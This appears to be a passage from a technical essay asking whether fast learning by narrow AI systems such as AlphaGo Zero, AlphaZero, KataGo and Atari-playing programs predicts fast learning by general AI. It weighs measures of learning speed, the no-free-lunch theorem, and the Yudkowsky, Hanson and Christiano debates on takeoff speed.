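# Does fast learning in narrow AI domains predict fast learning in general AI?

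## What the question asks and how learning speed is measured

In machine learning, a branch of artificial intelligence (AI), programs acquire skills from data or practice instead of following rules written by a programmer. Some programs have done this very quickly. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero reached a superhuman level at the board game Go after three days of games against itself. Other skills have come slowly, such as driving, which companies worked on for many years. Go programs and driving programs are both narrow systems, trained for a single task or a small family of tasks. A general system could perform, or learn, most of the tasks that people can. Researchers disagree about how much the learning speeds of narrow systems reveal about how fast a general system would learn.

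### The inference and its mirror image

The case for expecting fast learning has three premises:

1. Narrow systems have learned quickly.
2. A general system would learn by similar methods.
3. The tasks a general system must learn resemble the narrow ones in whatever made learning fast.

If all three hold, a general system would learn quickly too.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, drew a similar conclusion in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* (2017). He had long argued with the economist Robin Hanson over whether AI capabilities could leap ahead suddenly (a leap nicknamed "foom"). As Yudkowsky recalls it, Hanson expected progress to depend on knowledge built up domain by domain and on specialised parts from many companies. With AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's engineers discarded centuries of human Go knowledge, simplified the design of their earlier program, and produced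 a stronger player. Yudkowsky counted that as evidence for fast gains from simple, general methods.

Yudkowsky granted that AlphaGo Zero is not a general AI and that Go is a closed system, where a program can practise without touching the outside world. He replied that people still needed centuries to learn the game, so anyone who expects slow progress elsewhere must assume that the rest of the world holds lessons that even very fast thinkers cannot learn quickly. This challenge is fair where people have already written the lessons down. It is weaker where people can learn the answer only by treating a patient or waiting to see whether a product sells, and the third premise depends heavily on how much human work requires this kind of learning.

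Inefficient learning in narrow AI can also be taken as evidence that general AI will learn slowly. The argument is that narrow systems have needed far more examples than a person does, and that a general system would learn by similar methods on tasks where examples are scarce or slow to arrive. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) argue along these lines in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* ("AGI" stands for artificial general intelligence). They hold that people learn almost everything important by practicing in real time, one attempt after another, over 20 to 30 years, and that people already learn better from little information than existing algorithms do. Their example is an AI chef, which cannot bake a hundred soufflés one at a time, improving after each, any faster than a human chef can.

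That argument contains two claims. The claim about inefficiency is less of a problem for someone who expects fast learning, because a program that needs a thousand times as many attempts as a person still finishes first if it can make them a million times faster. The soufflé example is harder to answer, because a soufflé takes the same time to bake however clever the cook is.

The answer bears on how suddenly AI capabilities could grow. Governments and companies would have almost no time to respond if a general system could learn a new profession in a weekend, but they could watch and adjust if it needed a decade of supervised practice. Sotala (2016) similarly argues in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* that planning for AI systems that become powerful before anyone can react requires a very different approach from planning for gradual improvement over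 many decades. After reviewing research on human expertise, Sotala concluded that growth to a dominant position within days or weeks remained plausible. This means that the evidence did not rule out such growth, and it is not an estimate of likelihood.

### Five measures of speed

"Quickly" can refer to at least five quantities, and people often switch between them. Learning can be fast by one measure and slow by another. Suppose a company wants a program that plays a new card game. Its engineers spend three years on designs that fail. Then one design works, with 1,000 rented computers each playing 100,000 games overnight. Each computer performs ten trillion operations a second and costs $2 an hour to rent.

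| Measure | What it counts | The card-game program |
|---|---|---|
| Wall-clock time | How long the training run takes by the clock | 10 hours |
| Amount of experience | Games, images, words or miles the learner goes through | 100 million games |
| Training compute | Total arithmetic operations used in training | About 4 × 10²⁰ |
| Money | What the run costs | $20,000 |
| Development time | Years of designs, data and failed attempts before a system works | 3 years |

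A strong human player has perhaps played ten games a day for five years, or about 18,000 games. The program learned more than 4,000 times faster than that person in elapsed time, but its sample efficiency, meaning how little experience a learner needs to reach a given level, was more than 5,000 times worse. The company also waited three years for this result. A writer could use these same facts to argue either that machines learn fast or that they learn slowly.

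In real training records, too, a model can take less time to train but use far more compute. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, lists training times and compute for notable models since 2010. OpenAI trained GPT-1, an early language model, for 30 days with about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ operations. It trained GPT-3 for 15 days with about 3.1 × 10²³ operations, roughly 17,000 times as many in half the time.

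Wall-clock time also depends partly on business decisions. Epoch AI found that the length of training runs for the largest language models has grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020. It estimates that runs longer than about nine months are uneconomical, because a developer could start later with better chips and algorithms and get a better result. A 90-day run may therefore reflect a company's release schedule more than how hard the material was to learn.

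None of the five measures is the same as progress between successive models. If a company's spring model fails an exam and its autumn model passes, no system has spent six months learning the subject. The company trained a second model, probably with more data, more chips and better methods. Yudkowsky's essay contains both kinds of number: the three days that AlphaGo Zero trained, and the two years in which Go programs as a group went from never having come close to beating a professional to being far out of human reach. The three days describe one learner. The two years describe a field of engineers, and a forecast about how fast a general system would learn needs the first kind of figure. (A forecast of when anyone will build such a system needs the second.)

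### A simple model of training time

Most machine learning proceeds in rounds. The program tries something or reads some data, receives feedback, and updates its weights, the adjustable numbers that determine its behaviour. Many rounds have to follow one another, because what the program should try next depends on what it has just learned. These are sequential steps, and they give a rough formula for wall-clock time:

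training time ≈ number of sequential steps × (time to gather feedback + time to compute the update)

Suppose the soufflé-making machine needs 300 rounds of training, each with 50 minutes of cooking and 10 minutes of computing. Training then takes 300 hours.

Chips that run 100 times faster cut the computing to six seconds a round, but the total falls only to about 250 hours because the baking takes as long as before. A simulator, which is software that stands in for the real environment, shortens the baking step instead. If it returns a result in one second, training takes about 50 hours on the original chips and 35 minutes on the fast ones. The last case is roughly that of a Go program, whose practice games run entirely inside a computer. For the cook, the simulator's usefulness depends on whether simulated soufflés fall for the same reasons as real ones.

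Parallel copies can reduce the number of steps. Ten kitchens can test ten variations per round, so each update rests on more evidence, and the machine may need 60 rounds instead of 300. *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training* (McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei, 2018) found that this saving reaches a limit at anywhere from 20 to more than 10 million examples per update, depending on the task.

Even when feedback is instant, learning can be slow because updates must happen one after another, and adding computers may not be enough to speed it up. Min (2026), in *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining*, considers a language model with 70 billion weights trained on the same 10 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) about 214 times, until it has learned nearly all it can from them. Training on repeated text works best with small updates, so the run needs about 340 million of them. At 2.1 seconds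 each, that takes 22.6 years. The run would use only 6,144 chips, while xAI reportedly used about 100,000 to train its Grok 3 model, so a large company would be limited by time rather than by its supply of chips. Min calls the numbers illustrative, and they are a long extrapolation from experiments on models of at most 1.5 billion weights.

The feedback horizon is the time a learner must act before finding out whether it did well. A long horizon can slow learning in two ways. It makes each round longer, and it tends to increase the number of rounds needed, because a single result at the end of a long task gives little information about which of many decisions led to it. Kim and colleagues (2026) studied this second effect in *On Training Large Language Models for Long-Horizon Tasks*, using language models that act step by step. Training became more stable when they combined several small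 actions into one larger action or split a goal into subgoals, and performance improved on Sudoku, a sliding-block puzzle and web navigation. Models trained on shorter tasks could often manage longer ones without further training. These results are encouraging for fast learning, though all of the tasks have a clear test of success.

Plenty of human work has no such test. Sotala contrasts weather forecasters, who face the same problem every day and soon find out whether they were right, with intelligence analysts, who face a new problem each time and may never find out. Research on human experts finds real skill in work like the forecasters' and much less in work like the analysts'. In terms of the formula, no number of steps would be enough to learn a job without usable feedback, so a faster computer would not help.

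The formula covers one successful run. It leaves out earlier failed runs and the months engineers spend working out why they failed, so a system with a short training time can still take a long time to develop.

### Training and in-context learning

So far "learning" has meant training, in which the weights change. Modern language models can also improve without any change to their weights, which researchers call in-context learning. For example, a model given the rules of an unfamiliar game and a few sample moves may use them to play better at once. The improvement lasts only while the material stays in the model's input, so a new session starts without it unless someone, or the model itself, has saved notes.

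Training a large model takes weeks or months, while in-context learning can take seconds. But in-context learning depends on training. A model can make use of three sample moves because it was trained on an enormous amount of text about games, rules and much else. How quickly it learned the game therefore depends on whether we count the training time. The same problem arises with people, since a teenager who learns to drive in a few dozen hours has already spent about sixteen years learning to see, predict and move around obstacles.

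This casts doubt on the premise about similar methods. AlphaGo Zero spent its three days learning one game from scratch. If a general system picks up new tasks mostly in context, its speed will depend on transfer, the effect of earlier learning on later learning, and AlphaGo Zero's record is poor evidence about that because it had no earlier learning to draw on. A model that learns in context still has to wait to see how the soufflé comes out before it can improve the next one.

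### The no-free-lunch theorem

Some writers doubt that a general learner is possible even in principle, and they usually cite the no-free-lunch theorem, which the physicist and computer scientist David Wolpert published in the 1990s. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, set out a basic version. Take a finite set of cases, each of which has one of two labels. A learning algorithm is any rule that turns a set of labelled examples into a guess about every case. Count its error as the share of wrong guesses among cases outside the examples. The theorem is then:

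Every learning algorithm has an expected error of 1/2 on unseen cases when the error is averaged over all possible labellings, with equal weight on each.

In their example, an algorithm predicts on each of three mornings whether the oatmeal will be tasty, knowing only how it was on the mornings before. There are eight possible histories and 128 possible algorithms. Each algorithm makes no errors in one history, one error in three histories, two errors in three histories and three errors in one history. Averaged over the eight histories, a sensible rule ("expect what happened yesterday") therefore does no better than a perverse one ("expect the opposite").

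The No Free Lunch result depends on treating every labelling as equally likely. Under that assumption, the cases an algorithm has seen carry no information about the rest, so no algorithm can learn anything. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, stresses that the assumption is a tool for proving things and is not meant as a description of the world.

The usual reply is that real tasks share structure which a learner can exploit. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (Rathmanner and Hutter, 2011) calls the contrary assumption absurd for any real situation. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) gives evidence of this structure, using Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces some data. Real datasets compress a great deal, whereas at most about one in 500 of the datasets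 in the theorem's average can be shortened by even ten bits. Neural networks also tend to favour simple patterns. Goldblum and colleagues rearranged tables about airline delays and advertising clicks into images, and networks designed for photographs still generalised well on them.

Wolpert answers that replies of this kind assume a particular distribution of problems and then find, unsurprisingly, that some algorithms suit it. He argues that observing that the world is not uniform does not show which algorithm fits it. This is logically correct, but which algorithms fit real problems is an empirical question, and the experiments support Goldblum and colleagues by showing that one family of networks fits a wide range of them. The theorem is therefore no obstacle to a general learner for the tasks people care about. It also does not predict learning time in hours or days. It does support a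 modest point about the third premise, that success on one task is evidence about another only to the extent that the two have something in common.

### Judging systems by how quickly they adapt

The theorem reappears in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including the AI researcher Yann LeCun, 2026), which proposes that AI research drop generality as its goal. The paper argues that people are not general at all, because evolution fitted them to a narrow band of tasks. Even Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the best chess player in history, plays chess poorly compared with an ordinary computer. In place of AGI, the paper proposes Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence, a system that can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and can also adapt to useful tasks outside the human range. It is measured by how quickly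 it acquires new skills.

Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk object that the argument rests on a confusion between general and universal intelligence. They hold that a brain is general because it could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues respond that nobody has unlimited time, memory or data, and that under real limits people can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems.

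That response is right about all possible problems, but few people who use the word "general" mean all of them. Goldfeder and colleagues' appeal to the no free lunch theorem has the same weakness. They use it to argue that a system spread over every task must lose to specialists, but their own definition covers only useful tasks, so the theorem's average over all possible problems isn't relevant. Their case for specialists is stronger where it rests on practical evidence, such as the finding that training a network on several tasks at once can make it worse at each of them.

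Speed of adaptation is an appealing measure because nobody can test a system on every skill. But the proposal does not specify a unit of speed. A system that masters a new game overnight by playing 100 million rounds is fast if speed is measured in time but slow if it is measured in experience, so the choice of unit could change which of two systems ranks higher. It is also unclear how much earlier training should count. A 2019 definition by the researcher François Chollet, which Goldfeder and colleagues call the closest to their own, measures how efficiently a system acquires skills relative to its experience and built-in knowledge. This addresses both problems but is harder to calculate.

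Under the new definition, a system would count as general AI only if it learned new tasks quickly. General AI would then learn quickly by definition, and a narrow system's three days of learning Go would not be evidence for that claim. The open question would be whether anyone can build a system that adapts that quickly to work where feedback is slow, costly or unclear.

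## Go and chess: superhuman play after hours or days of training

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, each trying to surround more of the board than the other. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, but almost twenty years later the best Go programs still played like strong amateurs. Specialists expected grandmaster-level Go to be at least ten years away, as Plaat (2020) recalls in *Learning to Play*, a textbook on games and machine learning. In March 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest professionals, by four games to one.

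AlphaGo started by imitating expert human games. Its successor AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind presented in October 2017, used no human games. In December the company applied a more general version, AlphaZero, to chess and shogi (Japanese chess) as well as Go.

### How the programs learn

Both programs use reinforcement learning, which means acting and then adjusting to a reward. The reward comes from self-play, in which a program plays against copies of itself. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe a cycle of four steps:

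1. A neural network takes the board position and the recent moves as input and produces two outputs. One is a probability for each possible move (p). The other is a number (v) that estimates who will win, from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win. The weights are random at the start, so both outputs are worthless.
2. A tree search checks the network's proposals by looking ahead. AlphaGo Zero runs 1,600 simulations before each move, which takes about 0.4 seconds. Each simulation follows one line of play until it reaches a position that the search has not yet examined. The network evaluates that position, and the program averages the result into its score for every move along the line.
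3. The program plays a move, favouring those that the search visited most. It continues like this for both sides until the game ends and the rules settle the winner (z, which is +1 or −1).
4. Training adjusts the weights so that p moves closer to the search's move probabilities (π) and v moves closer to the actual result.

Within a simulation, the program always follows the move with the highest value of

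Q + k × P × √(total visits) / (1 + N)

Here Q is the average value found for the move so far, P is the network's probability for it, N is how often the search has already tried it, and k is a constant. A move therefore gets attention if the network likes it or if it has worked out well, and the bonus shrinks as the visits add up. The training step then reduces this quantity:

loss = (z − v)² − Σ π log p + c‖θ‖²

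The first term penalises wrong guesses about the winner, and the second penalises move probabilities that differ from those of the search. The last term keeps the weights (θ) small so that the network does not memorise its games.

Suppose the network gives a move a probability of 10%, but the search rates the resulting positions highly and uses 1,000 of its 1,600 simulations on that move. The search probability is then 62.5%, and training moves the network's probability up towards that. When a similar position comes up again, the search starts from a better guess and can use its simulations to look further ahead along the promising lines.

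The search greatly increases playing strength. On the Elo scale, where a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games, the best AlphaGo Zero network was rated 3,055 when it played the move it ranked highest without searching, and 5,185 with search.

After three hours of training, AlphaGo Zero was greedily capturing stones, much like a human beginner. By 19 hours, its games showed the fundamentals of territory and of keeping groups of stones alive. Human beginners learn early about ladders, which are capturing sequences that can run across the whole board, but AlphaGo Zero mastered them only much later in training.

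### The training records

Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, kept this cycle but removed some features that suited only Go. For example, rotating or reflecting a Go position does not change who is winning, so AlphaGo Zero got eight training examples from each position. Chess has no such symmetry, and AlphaZero does not use it in any of the three games. DeepMind trained a separate copy for each game, with the same network design and nearly identical settings.

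| Training run | Self-play games | Training time | Passed an earlier champion program | Match result after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, smaller network | 4.9 million | 3 days | AlphaGo Lee (the version that beat Lee Sedol), after 36 hours | Beat AlphaGo Lee 100–0 |
| AlphaGo Zero, larger network | 29 million | 40 days | | Beat AlphaGo Master, which had beaten top professionals 60–0, by 89–11 |
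| AlphaZero, chess | 44 million | 9 hours | Stockfish, after 4 hours | 155 wins and 6 losses in 1,000 games against Stockfish |
| AlphaZero, shogi | 24 million | 12 hours | Elmo, after about 2 hours | Won 91.2% of games against Elmo |
| AlphaZero, Go | 21 million | 34 hours | AlphaGo Lee, after 8 hours | Beat the three-day AlphaGo Zero 60–40 |

The chess and shogi results in the last column come from longer matches that Silver, Hubert and colleagues reported a year later in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*. That paper gives the training time for Go as 13 days instead of 34 hours, although both runs had 700,000 updates. The same number of updates can evidently take nine times as long, depending on how a team generates the games between updates.

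AlphaZero's short training time also depended on a large amount of hardware. DeepMind generated its games on 5,000 tensor processing units (TPUs), Google's chips for neural networks, and used dozens more to update the network. A single TPU would have needed about five years to generate the games that AlphaZero played in nine hours of chess training. Training AlphaGo Zero also took far more than the four TPUs Yudkowsky described, which are in the machine that the finished program plays on. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million training games in three days, or about 19 a second. If a game has around 200 moves at 0.4 seconds each, about 1,500 games must have been under way at any moment.

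All this hardware made each round of learning very short. AlphaZero's chess run made 700,000 updates in nine hours, or about one every twentieth of a second. A game of 100 moves took about four seconds, but thousands of games ran at once, so training did not have to wait for any one of them to finish. A cook who had to bake something for 50 minutes in each round of learning would need about 67 years to complete that many rounds.

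These figures leave out development time. Plaat traces the basic combination of search and evaluation to the early 1950s, and dates Monte Carlo tree search, the kind these programs use, to 2006. The network design came from image recognition. In the AlphaGo Zero paper, Silver and colleagues found that switching to that design added over 600 Elo points, and that merging two networks into one added about 600 more. They also tuned the search using a network from a preliminary run, and the three days don't include that run.

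### Converting games into years of human play

AlphaZero learned chess in hours, but it learned very little from each game. It played 44 million games in nine hours, or about 1,360 a second. A person who played eight games a day would need about 15,000 years to play as many. AlphaZero didn't need all of them to become superhuman. It passed Stockfish after four hours and roughly 19 million games, and it must have passed the best human players sooner, since chess programs were already much stronger than they were. But even a tenth of the games would take a person about 1,500 years.

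By a rough count, AlphaGo Zero played about a hundred times as many games as a dedicated human player, but only a millionth as many as humanity played in working out how to play Go well. The count relies on a commenter on Yudkowsky's essay, who guessed that a serious Go player plays about 44,000 games in a lifetime and that there have been some 120 million players in all, which makes about five trillion human games.

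Other commenters objected that people improve mostly by solving problems and analysing positions, so the number of games they play means little. This objection is reasonable, and it also applies to the program, which studies several hundred thousand positions in each game at 1,600 simulations a move.

The more useful comparison depends on whether a general system could read what people have already worked out. If it could, it would be in the position of the individual player, who inherits centuries of advice. If it had to discover everything for itself, as AlphaGo Zero did, the whole civilisation would be the better comparison.

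### What KataGo saved

Later work showed that much of the computing was avoidable. David Wu, who worked at the trading firm Jane Street, built a Go program called KataGo that also starts from random play and learns from its own games. Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, compared it with ELF OpenGo, Facebook's reproduction of AlphaZero. ELF had used 2,000 graphics processors (GPUs) for about two weeks, or 74 GPU-years. KataGo overtook it after 19 days on fewer than 30 GPUs, or 1.4 GPU-years, which is a saving of about 50 times. (Wu did not have the hardware to run the same comparison against AlphaZero itself.)

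Many of the savings came from getting more information out of each game. In AlphaZero's method, the part of the network that predicts the winner gets only one result per game, so it would benefit from many quick games, while the part that proposes moves benefits from slow, careful search. KataGo therefore searches thoroughly on about a quarter of its turns and quickly on the rest, and it learns move choices only from the thorough searches. It also learns to predict who will own each point on the board at the end of the game. If it loses because it misjudged one corner, this extra signal shows where the error was, which the result alone does not.

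Wu tested each change by leaving it out of a two-day run and measuring how much longer the program took to reach the same strength. Multiplying the factors gives a speed-up of about 3.6 times from four techniques that could apply to other problems and about 2.6 times from two sets of changes specific to Go, or roughly nine times in total. Wu suspects the true figure is higher, because several techniques were still becoming more useful when the runs ended, and attributes part of the remaining gap to differences in infrastructure.

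KataGo reduced the computing needed, but it took longer to train than ELF, and its 4.2 million games are close to the number in AlphaGo Zero's three-day run. The reduction may not carry over fully to other games. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) points out that finishing more long Go games and supplying more carefully searched chess positions may call for different ways of dividing up the computing. Still, a fifty-fold reduction so soon after AlphaZero suggests that the first system to learn something may be far from the most efficient one possible. This supports the case for fast learning, at least where computing is the bottleneck.

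### Why board games are easy to learn

At least five conditions made these records possible:

- The rules are exact and known. DeepMind programmed them in, so the search can work out precisely which position follows from any move. The program relies on this in real matches as well as in training.
- Practice costs almost nothing. The simulator is the game itself, so whatever works in practice also works in a match (simulated roads, by contrast, only approximate the ones that self-driving cars use).
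- A computer can calculate the winner. Nobody has to judge the play, and the program can score millions of games without any human involvement.
- Games are short. Even a long one ends after a few hundred moves, which takes seconds or minutes at training speed, so the feedback horizon is brief.
- The opponent is always well matched. A beginner who plays only against a champion loses every time and can't tell a slightly better move from a slightly worse one. In self-play the opponent improves along with the learner.

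*AlphaGo Zero Is Not A Sign of Imminent Human-Level AI* adds that Go involves no chance, that both players can see the whole board, and that the game waits while a player thinks. It concludes that the only challenging aspect of Go is the huge number of possible moves.

The method also worked on chess, a game with quite different rules. In the comments under Yudkowsky's essay, one reader had suggested that it should work on chess with almost no changes. Another replied that chess has a small board and depends more on exact calculation, and doubted that such a program could keep up with Stockfish on equal hardware. AlphaZero beat Stockfish within two months. The sceptic conceded that this was impressive, but estimated that AlphaZero had about 5,000 times as much processing power during the match, so the hardware was not equal. Still, the result makes the five shared conditions a more likely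 explanation of the speed than anything peculiar to Go.

Self-play can also leave a program with blind spots, because if both copies overlook the same kind of mistake, neither will punish it and the program may never learn to avoid it. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes programs built to exploit such blind spots in KataGo. They beat it, even though its latest networks had by then trained for over 15,000 GPU-days, about thirty times as long as the original. A program can therefore be superhuman against ordinary strong opponents without having learned everything about the game.

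AlphaZero's record doesn't show what happens when one of the five conditions is missing. DeepMind was fairly modest about the project. *AlphaZero* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018), the company's own account, acknowledges that AI systems often fail when a task changes even slightly, and describes mastering three games with one algorithm as a step towards overcoming this problem.

### Yudkowsky's argument for rapid gains

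Yudkowsky thought AlphaGo Zero counted against several of Robin Hanson's expectations. One was that AI would depend on accumulated human knowledge, and a DeepMind experiment supports Yudkowsky on this point. DeepMind trained a second network of the same design to predict human experts' moves. This network played better at first and remained better at predicting human moves, but the self-taught AlphaGo Zero was beating it within 24 hours.

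Hanson had also expected that no single laboratory would get far ahead, but AlphaGo Zero was a simple system from one laboratory. Yudkowsky suggested that if nobody else could build such a system, the reason was Google's chips, DeepMind's expertise, or both. DeepMind did pull ahead in Go, but others were soon able to use its methods. By 2019, Wu's KataGo had overtaken a leading reproduction of AlphaZero with fewer than 30 GPUs, which weakens this part of the argument.

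His broadest point was that AlphaGo Zero improved this fast even though it could not redesign itself and lacked whatever makes people so much more general than other animals, the two things he had expected to cause sudden growth. He saw little reason to expect slow gains from a system that had both. But a general system would also face harder problems, which may lack exact rules or a quick result, and AlphaGo Zero's record does not show whether the added ability or the added difficulty would matter more.

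Yudkowsky replied to the objection that Go is a closed system by pointing out that people still took centuries to learn it. He added that anyone who expects slow progress elsewhere must also believe that an AI cannot quickly learn hard-won facts from people, even though people learn them from one another. He proposed writing this assumption down and watching for evidence against it.

AlphaGo Zero is strong evidence against the view that reasoning itself must take a long time, because it worked out the consequences of known rules far faster than people do. But Go strategy follows entirely from the rules, so the program never had to learn any facts about the outside world. Its record therefore doesn't show whether such facts are slow to acquire. One commenter similarly argued that a general AI would know about most things the way someone who has never been to China knows about China, almost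 entirely from other people.

The Go and chess results strongly support the premise that narrow systems have learned quickly, if "quickly" means in little elapsed time, but they do not support the premise that a general system's tasks share whatever features of Go made learning fast. Yudkowsky responds by asking the other side to say what the difference is, and the five conditions are a reasonable place to start.

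### Hanson's reply

Hanson replied within days. He agreed that an economy based on AI could grow faster than today's, but he doubted that one system could improve so quickly that it overtook the rest of the world across a range of tasks as broad as the whole economy. He wrote that computer science already had many simple, general tools with superhuman results, such as methods for sorting lists or fitting a line to data, and that AlphaGo Zero was one more. Most practical problems, he argued, need complicated combinations of such tools, and the hard part is managing the complexity. He thought evidence about broad systems should come from other broad systems, and that the best available example was the human brain, which he took to be complex.

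Two years later, in *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, an interview with AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, he accepted that AlphaGo was "a lump", meaning an uneven jump in progress. But he thought computing had seen comparable lumps over the previous 70 years. He said people with long experience in AI could look at AlphaGo and list the simplifying assumptions that had made the problem easier.

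In his reply, Hanson mainly disputes the premise that a general system would learn by similar methods. Board games provide mixed evidence on this. AlphaZero succeeded at three games with nearly the same settings, which shows that one simple method can cover more than one task. However, the games are closely related, and DeepMind had to train a new copy from scratch for each, so nothing AlphaZero learned about chess helped it with shogi.

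Hanson's picture of AlphaGo Zero as one more tool also omits that the program replaced several older tools, including the hand-made features, the database of human games and the separate networks, and was stronger without them. That is some evidence that complexity can fall as ability rises. KataGo slightly supports Hanson's view, because Go-specific additions made its learning about 2.6 times faster. But AlphaZero had reached superhuman strength without them, so this kind of specialist knowledge saved time in Go but was not essential.

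I don't expect any board game to settle how much complexity a broad system needs. Language models are much better evidence because they handle many subjects with one fairly uniform design.

### Was AlphaGo a jump?

In a written debate with Yudkowsky in 2021, Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who expects more gradual progress, argued that AlphaGo's victory over Lee Sedol was less of a break with the past than it seemed. Go programs had gained about one stone of strength a year from 1980 to 2015 (a stone is a unit from the game's handicap system, worth roughly 200 Elo points). The first AlphaGo was four or five stones stronger than the best programs of four years earlier, and about one of those stones came from using more computing during play. The best human players were only a little stronger than that version.

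Yudkowsky suspected that someone had chosen stones as the measure in hindsight because they made the trend look smooth. Christiano answered that the graph dated from 2014, before AlphaGo. Specialists at the time do not seem to have seen the trend that way, since Plaat describes Go programs as having been stuck at strong amateur level for years.

Christiano's argument works less well for the programs that came next. By his figures, DeepMind's best system was about 3,200 Elo points above the programs of 2012, a gain that would have taken 16 years at the old rate but took about five. He made deductions for extra hardware and because self-play ratings tend to exaggerate gaps at the top. He first estimated that DeepMind was five or six years ahead of schedule, then raised this to about ten, which he agreed was a lot bigger.

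Christiano still did not expect general AI to arrive through a sudden jump like AlphaGo's. Few people had worked seriously on Go, so a well-funded team could find large improvements that others had missed. He thought such jumps become rarer as a technology grows more valuable and more people compete to improve it. According to Astral Codex Ten's summary of the debate, *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Yudkowsky pointed to AlphaGo as a sudden improvement, while Christiano pointed to chess programs, which had improved steadily.

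This dispute is about progress between successive programs, not how fast any one program learns. A system can learn extremely fast and still advance its field only a little if existing programs are already good. AlphaZero learned chess from scratch in nine hours, but its 155 wins, 6 losses and 839 draws against Stockfish amount to a lead of only about 50 Elo points. Draws are common in top-level chess, which compresses the ratings. In Go, similar methods put DeepMind about ten years ahead of the trend.

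## Atari games: how much play people and programs need

The Atari 2600, a home console released in 1977, ran simple games such as Pong, Breakout and Ms. Pac-Man. Machine learning researchers use these games because there are dozens of them, with very different rules, and most keep a running score. They also allow a cleaner test of sample efficiency than Go does, because there are figures for how many hours both the program and the person played, whereas estimating how many games a Go player plays in a lifetime takes guesswork.

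### DQN and its 39 days of play

DeepMind's DQN (deep Q-network), presented in an early version in 2013 and a fuller one in 2015, learned these games from the screen image and the score. Its network takes the last few frames as input and estimates a value, Q, for each joystick action. Q is the total reward expected after that action, with later rewards counting for less. DQN usually takes the action with the highest value, but occasionally takes a random one to try alternatives.

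It learns by making each estimate agree with the one that follows. After an action that earns reward r, training moves Q towards

r + γ × (the highest Q in the next position)

where γ is a discount slightly below 1. Suppose the network values moving left at 5, the move scores 1 point, and the best action from the new position has a value of 6. With γ at 0.99, the target is 1 + 0.99 × 6 = 6.94, so training raises the estimate from 5 towards 6.94. The trouble is that the 6 is itself a guess, and early in training it is close to random. News of a reward has to work its way back through a long chain of guesses, which takes a great deal of repetition.

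DQN played 200 million frames of each game. *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2021) estimates that this is around 925 hours, or 39 days without a break. The professional games tester whose scores DeepMind used for comparison had practised each game for about two hours.

### Scoring a program against a person

A point in Breakout is worth much more than a point in Ms. Pac-Man, so researchers convert raw scores to a common scale:

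human-normalised score = (program − random play) / (human − random play)

In Breakout, random play earns 1.7 points and the human tester earned 30.5. A program that earns 414.1 therefore has a normalised score of 412.4 / 28.8, or about 1,430% of the human level. In Ms. Pac-Man, random play earns 307.3, the tester earned 6,951.6, and the same program earns 1,281.2, which is a normalised score of about 15%.

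The average of those two results is over 700%, although the program is poor at one of the games. Averages across many games can mislead in the same way, so the median is more informative. Some researchers prefer the interquartile mean, which averages the middle half of the results. DQN's mean over a standard set of 26 games was 220% and its median was 96%.

A score of 100% also takes less skill than "human level" suggests, since it only matches a professional tester after an afternoon's practice. Researchers still use the tester's scores from DeepMind's 2015 paper, as *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) does. According to *Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence* (2025), some programs average more than 10,000% on this scale but still fall well short of human world records.

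### Learning from two hours of play

In 2019 Łukasz Kaiser and colleagues proposed Atari 100k, a benchmark that gives programs about as much practice as the tester had. A program gets 100,000 decisions in each of 26 games. At one decision every four frames, that is 400,000 frames, or 1 hour and 51 minutes of play, one five-hundredth of what DQN was allowed. Their program reached a median of 14% and beat the tester at two games.

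Ye and colleagues' program, EfficientZero, passed the human level in 2021, with a mean score of 194% and a median of 109%. It beat the tester at 14 of the 26 games. It starts each game with random weights and without the rules. It learns from the frames to turn the screen into a compact description, and to predict how that description and the reward will change after any given action. It then runs a tree search like AlphaZero's, with 50 simulations per decision, but searches through its own predictions instead of programmed rules. This gives it many predicted continuations to learn from for each moment of real play.

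DeepMind's MuZero already worked this way, but its median score was only 23% after the same two hours of play. Most of EfficientZero's improvement came from a richer training signal. MuZero learned its model of the game only from rewards, values and chosen moves, which give little information at each step. EfficientZero also compares its predicted description of the next screen with the description it computes from the real one, which provides hundreds of numbers to learn from even when no points are scored. When Ye and colleagues removed this comparison, the median fell from 109% to 34%.

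A second change was to have EfficientZero predict the total reward over the next few steps, without specifying the exact frame on which it will arrive. In Pong, for example, it is easy to see that a motionless paddle will miss the ball, but hard to say on exactly which frame the point will be lost. Without this change, the median was 55%. EfficientZero also re-evaluates its old experience using its current model, because it recorded that experience when it played less well. Removing this step mattered less, leaving the median at 84%.

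EfficientZero's savings, like KataGo's, needed no knowledge from outside the game.

### The record since 2021

*Bigger, Better, Faster* (Schwarzer, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2023) describes a program, BBF, that reached a similar level without a learned model. BBF is a descendant of DQN with a much larger network, which it updates eight times per decision, compared with DQN's one update every four decisions. That many updates would normally make a network fit its early experience too closely, so BBF periodically moves its weights part of the way back towards random values and relearns from the stored frames.

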